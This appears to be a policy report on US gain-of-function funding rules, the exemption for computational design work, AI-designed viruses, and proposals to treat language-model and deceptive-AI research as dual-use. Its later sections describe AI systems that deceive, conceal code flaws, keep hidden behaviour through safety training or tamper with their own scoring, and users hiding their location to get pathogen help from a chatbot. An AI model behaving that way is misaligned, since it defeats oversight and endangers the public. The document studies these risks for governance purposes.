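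*New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain of Function Research*, a summary by the law firm Butler Snow, advises federally funded institutions to expect to evaluate all their life sciences research, including ongoing and privately funded projects. The ban applies only to federal money. Purely computational work is exempt from the ban unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern.

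### One project under three policies

A hypothetical project shows how the tests differ. Suppose a fungus causes brown spots on tulips and does not infect people, animals or food crops. The Department of Agriculture has put it on the select-agent list to protect the bulb trade, but it was not one of the 15 agents in the 2014 policy. A plant laboratory wants to find out whether the fungus could adapt to lilies, so that growers know whether to keep the two flowers apart. It proposes to work in a sealed greenhouse and produce a strain that infects lilies.

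| | 2014 policy | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Not among the 15, so the test ends | Listed | No list; the fungus counts because it harms plants |
| Outcome | Not reached | Yes: new host | Yes: new host |
| Harm | Not reached | Probably no significant threat | Depends on how much lily losses would matter |
| Result | No DURC review | Probably outside Category 1 | Ordinary funding, or none |

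Under the 2014 policy, the question takes about a minute to answer. Under the 2024 policy, a committee has to decide whether someone who wanted to harm a grower with a lily disease would pose a significant threat to crops or other plants. Most committees would probably find no such threat. If one did, the laboratory would write a mitigation plan and could still do the experiment.

The project meets the outcome part of the 2026 policy's definition because the researchers are deliberately trying to change the fungus's host range. The classification then depends on whether an escape could cause substantial losses in a commodity "of importance to the agriculture system". If reviewers consider lilies important enough, the project is DGOF research and cannot receive federal funding, even if the work is done in a sealed greenhouse. The footnote on benefits would help little because it mentions only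 medical countermeasures. The laboratory could instead look for lilies with natural resistance, without altering the fungus.

If the Department of Agriculture took the fungus off its list, the project would fall outside the 2024 policy because the fungus would no longer be a listed agent. The 2014 policy already excludes the project for the same reason. The result under the 2026 policy would not change, because its test is based on consequences. Such a test treats two equally dangerous organisms alike even if officials have listed only one of them, but it leaves the tulip laboratory much less certain whether it may apply for a grant.

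### Lists against consequences

The 2026 policy removed the agent list that served as the first filter in Category 1 of the 2024 policy, which had let most researchers rule out that category without further assessment. The government describes the change as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), written for a federation of biological societies, describes it in much the same way. This description is accurate but slightly overstates the difference. The 2024 policy already required a judgement about risk in both categories, and Category 2 had no fixed agent list. The 2026 policy still has a list of outcomes.

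The argument for using a list as the filter is that anyone can check it. A researcher and an official who look up the same bacterium will get the same answer, without needing a theory of how an epidemic might start. A list also limits review to a small number of laboratories. It gives some protection to scientists who acted in good faith, since an auditor cannot easily claim later that an unlisted organism was obviously covered.

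One objection to using a list is that somebody has to add an agent before the policy covers it. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the new policy, argues that no number of lists could cover everything that life sciences research may produce, and he welcomes case-by-case review of the gray areas. Mirror organisms illustrate his point, because nobody has made one and so no list of known pathogens would include them. The 2024 policy partly addressed this problem with its rule for unranked agents, but the rule depended on an institution correctly guessing how dangerous something new would be, which meant judging consequences anyway.

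Critics accept that lists have gaps but doubt that researchers can apply the alternative to them. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Lipsitch as saying that the "error bars" for how officials could implement the policy run "from too permissive to too restrictive". His complaint is more persuasive because he wants strict controls and had praised the 2024 rules for their clarity. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. According to 虎嗅网, she also objects that scientists do experiments because they often cannot predict the results.

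Her point about prediction also applies to the 2024 policy, which required reviewers to anticipate outcomes too. But under that policy, a researcher with an unlisted microbe did not have to make a formal Category 1 prediction, and a wrong prediction did not risk a stated five-year penalty. Cautious institutions may now report almost everything as potential DGOF research, which would overwhelm the new review body, or discourage the work altogether.

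虎嗅网 reports that NIH paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually consider it a likely source of a dangerous outbreak. The 2024 policy's agent list explicitly excludes the tuberculosis bacterium. A defender of the pause could argue that a strain resistant to the main drugs would be a serious threat even if it was not listed, and that resistance is one of the seven outcomes. That defense is weaker for some of the other paused projects, which studied antibodies against deadly viruses and did not use the pathogens directly. NIH made these decisions under the executive order, before the new policy had defined "serious consequences", so they show how officials used a vague standard rather than how the 2026 review will work.

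One possible compromise is to keep judging research by its consequences but specify how to measure them. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt a transparent decision framework with defined, objective criteria for DGOF research. Such criteria could restore some of the predictability of a list without naming organisms. They would have to define what the policy leaves open, such as how large a loss is significant and how likely a "substantial risk" has to be.

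Companies that make DNA to order face a similar change. According to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026), they had looked for sequences resembling those on a government list, but under a federal standard they were expected, from October 13, to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. Officials had promised to issue guidance on how to do this before the deadline, but had not done so when Ram wrote on October 2.

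### Since July 2026

Much of the dispute over the 2026 policy is about guidance that the agencies have to write. The policy gave them 90 days to establish the review body and 120 days to issue implementation guidance and publish a list of foreign entities of concern. Counting from July 20, those periods ended on October 18 and November 17. 虎嗅网 gives October 26 for the review body, which is 90 days from the policy's public release on July 28. Institutions have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to set up their review entities and name a contact person. The policy's introduction gives the agencies 180 days, rather than 120, to issue their guidance.

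On July 28, NIH published the notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which uses the 120-day deadline. It keeps flagged projects on hold until both the guidance and the review mechanisms exist, after which NIH can process them under the new rules. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described the projects as paused. Public reporting through early December does not seem to mention finished guidance, a membership list for the review body, or a list of foreign entities, so it is unclear how much progress the agencies have made.

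NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued on August 19, proposes replacing the agency's guidelines on genetically engineered material with a laboratory safety policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk work. The comment period closed on October 19. The proposed policy concerns the safe handling of organisms, and investigators could not use it to determine whether a project counts as DGOF research.

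## Why purely computational work falls outside the rules

Biologists can now do much of the early work on a new protein or virus entirely on a computer. One program generates a genetic sequence, another predicts how the product will behave, and the result is a file. US biosecurity policy has mostly not covered this in silico research. In 2024 officials encouraged institutions to review some of it voluntarily, and in 2026 they exempted nearly all of it from the ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research.

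### The voluntary guidance of 2024

The US government's 2024 policy addressed computational research in section 6.2.2, "Research Outside of Policy Scope". The section encouraged institutions to oversee research, regardless of who funded it, that could produce dual-use models "directly enabling the design of a PEPP or a novel biological agent or toxin". (A PEPP is a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential.) An institution that followed this advice would weigh the benefits against the risks, decide whether the work should go ahead and, if necessary, plan how to share the results and datasets responsibly.

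The word "directly" kept the section narrow. A program that predicts the shape of any protein might help someone design a toxin, but it would be only one of many steps, so most reviewers would probably have excluded it. The U.S. government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) gave a clearer case, a tool built to predict which changes would make a pandemic pathogen more dangerous, and encouraged developers of such a tool to work through the same questions as laboratory scientists. They could then publish in full, in part or not at all.

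The guidance made clear that all this was optional: "The scope of the Policy does not cover in silico research." It described best practices as still under development and invited researchers to discuss hard cases with their funders, partly so that officials could improve the guidance.

Purely computational work fell outside Category 1 because the three-part test required a listed agent or toxin, and a project that exists only on a computer does not involve one. The policy's definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC) alone would not have excluded such work. It covers life sciences research that yields dangerous "knowledge, information, products, or technologies", and the policy counts bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data, among the life sciences, so a design model could meet the definition.

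The 2026 policy that replaced it contains nothing like section 6.2.2.

### The 2026 clause

The current policy, in the text that ASPR hosts, applies when a proposal "includes plans to create or modify a biological agent" in a way that would be DGOF or potential DGOF research, even if the plans came from a computer. But purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". This exemption covers building models and software and using them "to design novel forms of biological agents", so a scientist may use federal money to design a virus even when the policy bars using federal money to make it.

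The policy's definitions lead to much the same result. DGOF research is "research with a biological agent", and a biological agent is a microorganism, infectious material or a component of either. If officials had written "life sciences research" instead, the ban could have covered design software, because the policy's definition of that phrase again includes bioinformatics. The table of restricted research uses the broader phrase only for international projects. A sequence in a file is not a component of a microorganism, but DNA made from that sequence might be, since the definition includes synthesized components that can cause harm. A computational project could therefore come under the rules once it receives DNA ordered from a synthesis company.

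The exception for entities of concern also comes from the international rules. These entities are foreign countries, institutions and individuals that officials must list. Federal agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a listed country, or research that a listed institution or person conducts outside the United States. These restrictions depend on who does the work and where, not on how dangerous it is. A team in Ohio could get a grant to design a new pathogen, but a harmless computer study of wheat proteins would be ineligible for federal money if it were done in a listed country.

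Computational biologists applying for federal life sciences funds must still make the policy's written attestation, but a team that only writes software should be able to answer no.

It is unclear whether the promised interagency group on AI and biology has met. The policy sets no deadline for the group and does not require it to publish anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on November 16, restates the computational clause but does not mention the group.

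### Designs as hypotheses

The usual argument for the exemption is that a design on a computer is only a guess about what would happen in a living thing. Lynda Stuart made this argument in April 2025 at the National Academies workshop on sharing computational biology. *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025), a chapter of the workshop proceedings, quotes her as saying that designs become a worry as biological agents "only when they are transferred into the physical world". Until then, researchers have many hypotheses to filter and test.

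Stuart had co-chaired *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a National Academies report published the same year. According to her summary of its findings, AI helped biologists most with generating ideas and designs, and less with building and testing them. She said the tools were powerful for designing molecules, a fairly simple task with abundant data, but could not handle a task as complex as making a highly transmissible virus, because the data did not exist. Gigi Gronvall added that a virus's danger also depends on its host. H5N1 influenza, for example, appears to be more lethal in cats than in people, and existing datasets seldom include information on how a host would respond to a new virus.

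Untested designs are hard to review. Gronvall thought it nearly impossible to predict how a design would perform in the laboratory or how an attacker might use it. A committee would also have to consider many designs, most of them harmless. An untested design gives an attacker less help than the 2012 H5N1 papers did, which reported changes that had already worked in ferrets.

Supporters of the exemption can also point out that the government can still intervene later, when someone orders the DNA. On November 5, 2026, the White House released a policy that requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and the sequences those customers order. The Congressional Research Service notes that these duties fall on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on the developers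 of design tools.

That check applies only to federally funded science, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend it. Screening can also fail. The National Academies' *Challenges Related to the Dissemination of Biological Study Results, Models, and Tools* (2025) describes a test by Microsoft and DNA suppliers in which AI tools altered protein sequences enough to get them past some screening systems. Companies have since patched their software to reduce the problem.

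### AI-designed viruses

Later experiments have shown that AI can design the whole genome of at least one kind of virus. In September 2025 researchers posted a preprint about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, whose genomes they had designed with AI. *Science* published the study in August 2026. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that the new viruses endanger only the bacterium *E. coli* and are more than 90 percent similar to known ones. Wain-Hobson points out in *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm* that only 16 of the 285 designs the team built worked, a success rate of 5.6 percent, and asks whether that is a success or a failure for AI.

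The 269 failures support Stuart's argument, because the team had to build the viruses to find out which designs worked. But a low success rate offers little protection if testing is cheap. If every design had the same independent chance of working, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − 0.944ⁿ,

which is about one half for 12 attempts and 94 percent for 50. Roger Brent of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center had told the workshop that a design tool does not have to be completely accurate to be effective. Stuart agreed, and said that the ability to filter out bad designs mattered more than the ability to produce them, because good filters reduce the laboratory work.

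These odds do not carry over to viruses that infect people. The researchers trained their AI on 14,266 genomes from a single group of bacteriophages, and Wain-Hobson expects the data on how an animal virus adapts to spread between people to be tiny by comparison. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* reports that Evo 2, one of the models in the study, performed poorly on proteins from human viruses, which its developers had left out of the training data. Testing is also much harder because, although a laboratory can quickly see whether a bacteriophage kills bacteria, nobody can ethically test whether a new virus spreads among people.

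The bacteriophage study therefore weakens the claim that viruses are too complex for AI to design, at least when the virus is small and researchers have plenty of data on its relatives. But it does not remove the need for a laboratory. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) notes that a larger share of protein designs now work but that production still depends on a physical supply chain. The presenter of RAND's podcast episode *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) called the bacteriophage result a "powerful warning sign". Allison Berke, an engineer at RAND, told Pappas that researchers do not have a good sense of how fast the first signs of viral design ability would turn into full ability, and mentioned six months and a year as possibilities.

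### Copies outside the project

The case against the exemption is stronger for models than for individual designs, because a design is a single guess, while anyone with a model can produce as many guesses as they like. The 2026 policy applies to funded proposals and the institutions behind them, but a published model can reach people with no connection to either. In the National Academies' *Potential Solutions and Considerations for Implementation* (2025), Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says, "Once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control." The bacteriophage model is open-source, and Pappas reports that people have already fine-tuned it for other tasks.

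The 2026 policy stops federal funding for turning AI-assisted designs into real pathogens, but a private laboratory that takes no federal money could still do this work unless another law prevented it. Wain-Hobson therefore overstates the policy's effect by praising it as a ban.

Publishing a model also makes it harder to correct a mistake. A laboratory scientist whose federally funded project turns out to be DGOF research has to stop and report it. Developers who discover that their published model is dangerous can stop working on it, but they cannot stop others from doing so. Taking the files down may also backfire. Steinn Sigurðsson, who spoke at the workshop about running a preprint server, warned that removing material can draw attention to it, so leaving it up is sometimes safer.

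The workshop also heard about a chemistry case in which Sean Ekins and his colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals used their drug-discovery model to design molecules resembling known toxins for a conference demonstration. Ekins had no training in dual-use issues and did no risk assessment. Because he owned the company, he was also responsible for overseeing his own work. After an article about the work appeared, people contacted him wanting to use the technology to design chemical weapons, and he refused. If he had released the model, they could have used it without asking him.

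A company that keeps its weights private has more control, though users may still get around it. Kaelber recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude model for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. The Congressional Research Service adds that Anthropic described the users as working scientists and did not claim they intended harm. The 2026 policy's rule on entities of concern governs research grants, so it would not stop someone abroad from asking a chatbot for help.

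### A study without a laboratory

Suppose a university team has a federal grant to train a model that predicts how a respiratory virus might change to escape existing antibodies. The team wants to help vaccine makers prepare for new variants. It does no laboratory work. It publishes a paper describing ten possible variants and releases the model's weights.

The 2024 guidance used almost exactly this kind of tool as its example. The guidance would have encouraged the university to assess the project, and a committee might have suggested publishing the paper but keeping the weights private. The university could have ignored it without penalty. Under the 2026 policy, the team can attest that it is not doing DGOF research because it does not work with a biological agent. The government's review body would not have to assess the project, although it may randomly audit up to a quarter of such negative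 attestations each year. If an audit confirmed the team's answer, the policy would still not prevent the team from releasing the weights.

If another federally funded laboratory then wanted to make one of the ten variants, the policy would apply. The laboratory would need a review and might have to abandon the plan.

The hypothesis argument works fairly well for the ten variants in the paper. Some of them are probably wrong, an attacker would have to make and test them, and vaccine makers might benefit from the warning. It works less well for the weights, because someone with a laboratory could use them to generate thousands more variants, test a few, and retrain the model on the results to improve its next predictions. How worrying this is depends on how accurate the model is and how difficult the virus is to make. A reviewer could ask about both before the release, but the 2026 policy does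 not require anyone to.

### If-then rules and journal editors

London had asked the workshop to focus on how researchers share their work rather than how they conduct it. One proposal was to write "if-then" rules in advance, an idea that also appears in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. A participant gave the example that if a model enables the design of a novel pathogen with high fidelity, experts review it before publication. Stuart suggested basing the decision to publish a design on its function and how easily and accurately someone could make it. Diane DiEuliis of the National Defense University would start with the outcomes to prevent and work backward to the point where information becomes dangerous.

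Such rules would exempt most models, and developers would know in advance what could trigger a review. But someone has to decide what counts as "high fidelity" and then measure it. According to the National Academies' account, James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience pointed out that researchers cannot make worrying proteins in a laboratory just to test whether they would work as weapons. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which develops protein models, said the company tests them on harmless tasks that require similar abilities.

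Journals have no general rule of this kind. "We don't really have a good general solution," Vinson told the workshop. She said that journals usually expect authors to share data and code but make exceptions for privacy and biosecurity. Editors handle biosecurity cases individually and consult several experts when they are unsure.

Kenneth Oye of MIT described two cases in which journal editors made different decisions. An editor at *Science* received a paper on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. She consulted experts, including federal law enforcement, and limited the published details. An editor at *Nature* considered a paper on making opiates in yeast and decided not to restrict it. Oye thought this approach reasonable if the editors and authors are trustworthy. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan, a founding member of the NSABB, thought publication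 was "way too late" to try to stop something. He cited the American Society for Microbiology, whose review committee has asked authors for changes but has never rejected a paper over safety or security.

An editor may also never see the model. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that developers can release weights before they submit a paper, and that many post their tools online without seeking publication. Any review then has to come from the developer or its institution. EvolutionaryScale asks outside experts whether a new model would make harm more likely. Lawrence Livermore is extending its DURC and PEPP reviews to computational research, but Brase said that the laboratory still lacked the tools and policies to make these decisions consistently.

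Some workshop participants suggested that an interagency group could give researchers unified guidance on particular cases. The group that the White House promised in 2026 is tasked only with monitoring the field.

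## Rewriting the categories of concern for language models and AI research

US policy leaves most AI research outside the biosecurity rules, but some researchers think the method behind those rules would suit AI if its categories were rewritten. Grinbaum and Adomaitis, of the French atomic energy commission (CEA), tried this in a 2023 preprint that a journal published in 2024. They wrote an AI counterpart for each of the seven categories that the US biosecurity advisory board (NSABB) proposed in 2007, which are very close to the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy. They concluded that research on large language models is dual-use research of concern (DURC).

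### The argument

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Research of concern poses a dilemma, because the same work can seriously threaten security and greatly benefit society. This can happen outside biology.
2. Nothing in the definition of DURC prevents people from applying it to AI.
3. Language models have a built-in potential for misuse, whatever a particular user intends, and nobody can foresee all the misuses.
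4. Models are becoming cheap to build and adapt, so more people can misuse them.
5. Language models fit the seven categories, once reworded.
6. Research on language models is therefore DURC.

The first premise is easy to accept. The evidence for the fourth is mixed. Grinbaum and Adomaitis compare cheap models to the standardized genetic parts that let amateurs take up synthetic biology, and cite Alpaca, a small model that a Stanford team made in 2023 for very little money. Alpaca shows that adapting a model is cheap, but the team fine-tuned a model that Meta had trained, so it doesn't show that building a powerful model is cheap.

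They also answer an obvious objection, that dangerous microbes exist in nature while people make AI. They reply that the altered H5N1 viruses did not exist in nature either, and biologists still had to decide whether the work was of concern. This is a good answer, but it doesn't address a more serious difference. Reviewers can anticipate much less about a general-purpose model than about an experiment on a particular microbe.

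### A misattributed definition

For the second premise, Grinbaum and Adomaitis quote a definition that they credit to the National Academies' 2004 Fink report. It covers research that could reasonably lead to results that "could be directly diverted and / or pose a threat" to public health, the environment or national security. The report's executive summary instead describes a "dual use" dilemma and uses a list of seven classes of experiment to identify work that needs review. The quoted definition looks more like a loose version of NSABB's 2007 definition, perhaps after translation into another language and back.

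The mistake matters because the words "and / or" remove NSABB's requirement of directness. Under the quoted version, a result that might somehow pose a threat qualifies, even if an attacker would need years of further work. Language models meet this looser test much more easily.

The official definitions also apply less readily to AI than the second premise suggests. The one Shea quotes from NSABB's 2004 charter covers "biological research" that people could misuse to pose a "biologic threat", and the later US policies refer to life sciences research. Deleting those words would extend the rules, which would need its own justification.

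### The seven pairings

The table shortens the wording of both columns.

| NSABB category | Counterpart for language models |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent or toxin more harmful | More persuasive disinformation, deepfakes and stronger cyberattacks |
| Disrupts immunity or a vaccine, without a clinical or agricultural justification | Models outpace fact-checking, watermarks and content moderation |
| Makes an agent resist treatment or evade detection | Unpredictable or undetectable behavior, with no robust way to control it |
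| Makes an agent more stable, transmissible or easy to disseminate | Disguised malicious code or intent, and text produced too fast to control |
| Changes the range of hosts | Low costs let more people carry out attacks |
| Makes a population more susceptible | People depend on AI-generated content and lose trust in their sources |
| Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | New kinds of harm, and automated versions of known attacks |

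The pairing for susceptibility keeps the original logic best. In both columns, a population becomes easier to harm while the threat stays the same. But the biological category covers experiments that weaken a population's defenses, while dependence on AI comes from millions of people adopting a product, so a reviewer could hardly attribute it to one research project.

The first pairing works if the "agent" is an attack that a model makes more effective, such as a phishing campaign, but not if it is the model itself. Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge that AI systems are not inherently harmful in the way toxins are.

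Fact-checking and moderation are reasonable counterparts to immunity, since all three are defenses that a population already has. But NSABB's category covers research that defeats a defense, while the AI counterpart mostly covers defenses that have failed to keep up. The AI counterpart also omits the exception for justified work, which it would need because researchers often break a watermark to help its developers improve it.

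The third pairing keeps evasion of detection but mostly loses resistance to treatment. A better match for resistance would be a model that keeps a harmful behavior after developers try to train it away. Grinbaum and Adomaitis instead mention developers who release models without enough protection against copying or against attacks that infer private information. These are security failures by developers, which are a poor match for drug resistance because resistance is a property of the microbe itself.

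Disguising malicious code is also a way to evade detection, so it belongs in the third row rather than the fourth. The speed at which models produce text fits the fourth, though a program that copies itself between computers would be a closer counterpart to a transmissible virus.

The counterpart to host range is a poor match, because a pathogen's host range concerns its victims and the counterpart concerns the attackers. A closer match would be a scam that used to work only in English and now works in Hungarian, or malicious software adapted to a second operating system. Cheap access matters, but under the biological rules it would affect the judgement of how easily someone could misuse a result, not the list of outcomes.

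The last pairing is also weak because nothing in the AI version corresponds to reviving an extinct agent. Phishing and social engineering are old, and automating them resembles making a known agent more harmful, which is the first category.

A larger problem is that NSABB's categories describe how an experiment changes an agent, whereas most of the counterparts describe what people can do with language models in general. The counterparts are a useful list of risks, but they would not help a committee choose which of two projects to review.

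### From single experiments to a whole field

Suppose a university has three projects on language models. One team studies why models make mistakes in Finnish grammar. Another compresses a translation model so that it runs on a phone. A third has a model write phishing messages and measures how many volunteers click on them. If all language-model research counts as dual-use research of concern (DURC), all three projects need special review.

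Someone applying NSABB's method would ask what each project is likely to change. The grammar study would almost certainly need no further review, and the phishing study might need it, depending on whether it gave attackers something they did not already have. The rewritten host-range category could cover even the seemingly harmless translation project, because that project makes a model cheaper to run.

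Biologists have not classified whole fields in this way. The H5N1 dispute was about two papers, not all influenza research. A label for a whole field is also open to the kitchen-knife objection, because it doesn't help a committee decide where to spend its time.

A better argument for a broad label is that developers may discover some of a model's abilities only after training it, so a committee might reasonably treat the training of a very capable model as a single project of concern. Grinbaum and Adomaitis may have meant something like this, since at one point they limit their claim to "powerful" generative AI. But they never define "powerful", and they leave the word out when they restate the conclusion after their table.

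They also stress that the label would not prohibit anything and point out that gain-of-function research continues. This was more reassuring in 2023, before the US funding ban. AI researchers who accept a similar label cannot assume it will only lead to a review.

### Limits and recommendations

Grinbaum and Adomaitis think the biological framework failed to make a lasting impact on science, partly because scientists could not put its language into practice. Guidance asked biologists to consider scenarios that were "credible", "realistic" or "plausible", as well as some that were "highly unlikely but still credible", across fourteen categories of damage. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also say that people can manipulate the weighing of risks against benefits. Such weighing would be especially difficult for language models, because researchers have listed 21 types of harm but the benefits are hard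 to quantify, and developers often build a model without a particular use in mind.

Another concern is that strict rules would discourage developers from publishing models and would burden less established research teams most. Reviewers can realistically look only a few years ahead, while models may change language and culture gradually. Most large developers do not depend on government grants, so funding conditions would have little effect on them.

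In slides dated November 2023, Grinbaum and Adomaitis use several of the same points to explain why the call for a moratorium on powerful language models failed. It is not obvious why DURC would do better. They answer that the label has political and symbolic value because it would show that governments recognize how much language models affect society. They also hope it would help divide responsibility among the people who design a model, choose its data, build products with it and use it. They consider a developer's responsibility real but limited, like a parent's for a child.

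They end with recommendations:

- Test models for deliberate abuse with standard benchmarks, and for unintended harm with independent human testers. Publish the results with the model.
- Evaluate training datasets and use data of high quality.
- Put hidden watermarks in AI-generated text so that people can tell it from human writing.
- Avoid filtering so heavily that the models' language, and eventually their users' language, becomes bland.
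- Set norms for sharing responsibility.

Several of these practices are sensible, but none uses the seven categories, and a developer could follow them all without ever deciding whether a project was of concern. The testing is the closest to a biosecurity review, but a biology committee can assess an experiment before it begins, while testers need an existing model.

### Levels for research on deception

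The EU's AI Act bans the marketing and use of AI systems that deceive people in ways that cause significant harm, but exempts research. A newer and much narrower proposal, *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026), suggests filling this gap by sorting individual projects into four Deception Research Levels.

Starace and colleagues based their four levels on biosafety levels, the four grades of laboratory precautions for handling microbes. The lowest grade is for microbes not known to make healthy adults ill, and the highest is for those that pose a high risk of life-threatening disease with no available treatment. Biosafety levels are mainly meant to prevent accidents, but Starace and colleagues score the harm that could follow from misuse, which brings their scheme closer to dual-use research of concern (DURC).

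The scheme applies to a system that intentionally causes someone to accept a false claim but does not itself operate as though the claim were true. "Intentionally" refers to what the system is designed to do, so no one has to decide whether a machine has beliefs. Misleading someone with true statements counts as deception, but a chatbot's factual error does not.

An evaluator scores the project from 1 to 4 on five dimensions:

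- **Pillar implication (P):** how many of five ethical principles misuse would violate. The principles are doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice, and being understandable and accountable.
- **Severity (S):** how bad the harm could be, however unlikely it is.
- **Reversibility (R):** how hard the harm would be to undo.
- **Scale (C):** how many people it could affect, from one person to a whole society.
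- **Vulnerability (V):** whether it would fall mainly on people less able to protect themselves, such as children or people in crisis.

The highest score decides the level:

level = max(P, S, R, C, V).

Each level adds safeguards to those below it. Level 1 requires ordinary ethics approval and documentation. Level 2 adds restricted access to the code and limits on published detail. At level 3, researchers must also develop ways to detect and counter the deception, and have outsiders review the work before publication. At level 4, they must also notify the government, undergo outside security audits and remove critical details from publications. Starace and colleagues admit that the level 3 requirement to detect and counter deception may require methods that nobody has yet found.

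Researchers' intentions are not supposed to affect the score. Starace and colleagues argue that the same mechanism can deceive players in a game or victims of fraud, and that a published method reaches people who do not share its inventor's aims. The biological categories do not depend on motives either, but after applying them, a DURC committee weighs the project's benefits in deciding how the work should proceed.

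### Eight scored cases

Starace and colleagues scored eight published systems, six of which appear in the table. The other two play hidden-role games, and they scored 1 and 2 on every dimension.

| System | P | S | R | C | V | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solly, which bluffs at Liar's Poker | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cicero, which negotiates in the board game Diplomacy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
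| A coding assistant that conceals security flaws | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A model whose hidden behavior survives safety training | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| A system that hides favors to companies in draft laws | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| A model that tampers with its own scoring | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The order is plausible because Solly's bluffs matter only within its game, while the lobbying system worked on real bills from the US Congress, and human raters judged 82.6 percent of the hidden benefits to be substantial. The coding assistant's average score of 2 would put it with Cicero, but under the highest-score rule, its one score of 3 raises it to level 3.

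The same rule makes the result depend heavily on single judgements. If an evaluator gave the last model 3 for reversibility, the model would drop a whole level. Under this rule, random scoring errors also tend to raise the level. Suppose a project deserves 2 on all five dimensions, and an evaluator has a one-in-ten chance of scoring each dimension too high. If the errors are independent, the project has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, chance of ending up above level 2. Starace and colleagues accept some excess caution because they think underrating a concentrated risk would be worse.

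Some of the scores are debatable. The lobbying system gets a 4 (irreversible) for reversibility because undoing a law takes the full legislative process. Legislatures do repeal laws, so a 3 (difficult to reverse) seems more accurate. The system's other scores would still put it at level 4.

Purpose also re-enters the scoring. Starace and colleagues justify the coding assistant's high score partly by saying it has no beneficial purpose, although the study behind it warned developers about an unexpected danger of fine-tuning. When they score their own project, a deceptive game character, they mention that they documented it for defensive purposes. They put it at level 2, though they write that its design has "no demonstrated defense", and an outside evaluator might have rated it higher.

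Starace and colleagues concede that their scheme would not have flagged Cicero in advance, because nobody had set out to build a deceptive system. Cicero's developers tried to make it largely honest, but it withheld messages that would have revealed its hostile plans, and 82 human opponents played against it without being told it was an AI. The scheme is also meant for use during a project, but unlike the US biological policies, it gives little guidance on who must act when something unexpected emerges.

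In borderline cases, Starace and colleagues also ask whether the deception would work in real settings as it stands. This is much like the DURC test of whether someone could misuse a result with little or no modification. They found they had been using this test before they wrote it down, but kept it as a tie-breaker because the other dimensions partly reflect it.

The scheme is voluntary, and only its designers apply it in the paper. They call for independent evaluators to score the same studies and compare results. They also suggest that researchers state a level in the ethics section of conference papers, and that funders require extra review at level 3 and above.

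### Germany's committees for every field

Germany has for years used a system that covers all disciplines. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main research funder, and Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, issued recommendations in 2014, after the H5N1 dispute, and set up a joint committee to promote them. *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024) reports on the committee's work.

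The recommendations cover research that others could misuse to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. Such research is "of concern" if misuse can occur directly and the potential damage is significant. This definition keeps the tests of directness and scale but does not list microbes or outcomes, so it does not require an AI equivalent of biological criteria such as host range. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert give examples from many fields, including movement analysis that could be used for mass surveillance and speech recognition that could be used to monitor conversations.

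This definition, like the one in the 2026 US policy, is so general that it is hard to apply consistently. But a mistake has less serious consequences in Germany, where the local ethics committees only give advice and the researcher remains responsible for the decision. DFG asks applicants to check their own projects. If they see a direct risk of significant misuse, they must describe the risks, the benefits and any precautions. The joint committee has also published checklists, some to help researchers decide whether they need advice and others to help committees handle a case and reach a conclusion.

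At least 122 such committees advise more than 300 institutions. In four surveys covering 2016 to 2023, they reported at least 124 cases, nine of which ended in a clearly negative opinion. That is about one case per committee in eight years, across all disciplines. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert conclude that research of concern is a rare exception in universities and research institutes. The figures are consistent with that view and make it harder to believe that all of a field as large as language-model research belongs in the category. But the case counts may be too low, because Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert also report that many institutions lack established procedures and that researchers are often unaware of the ones that exist.

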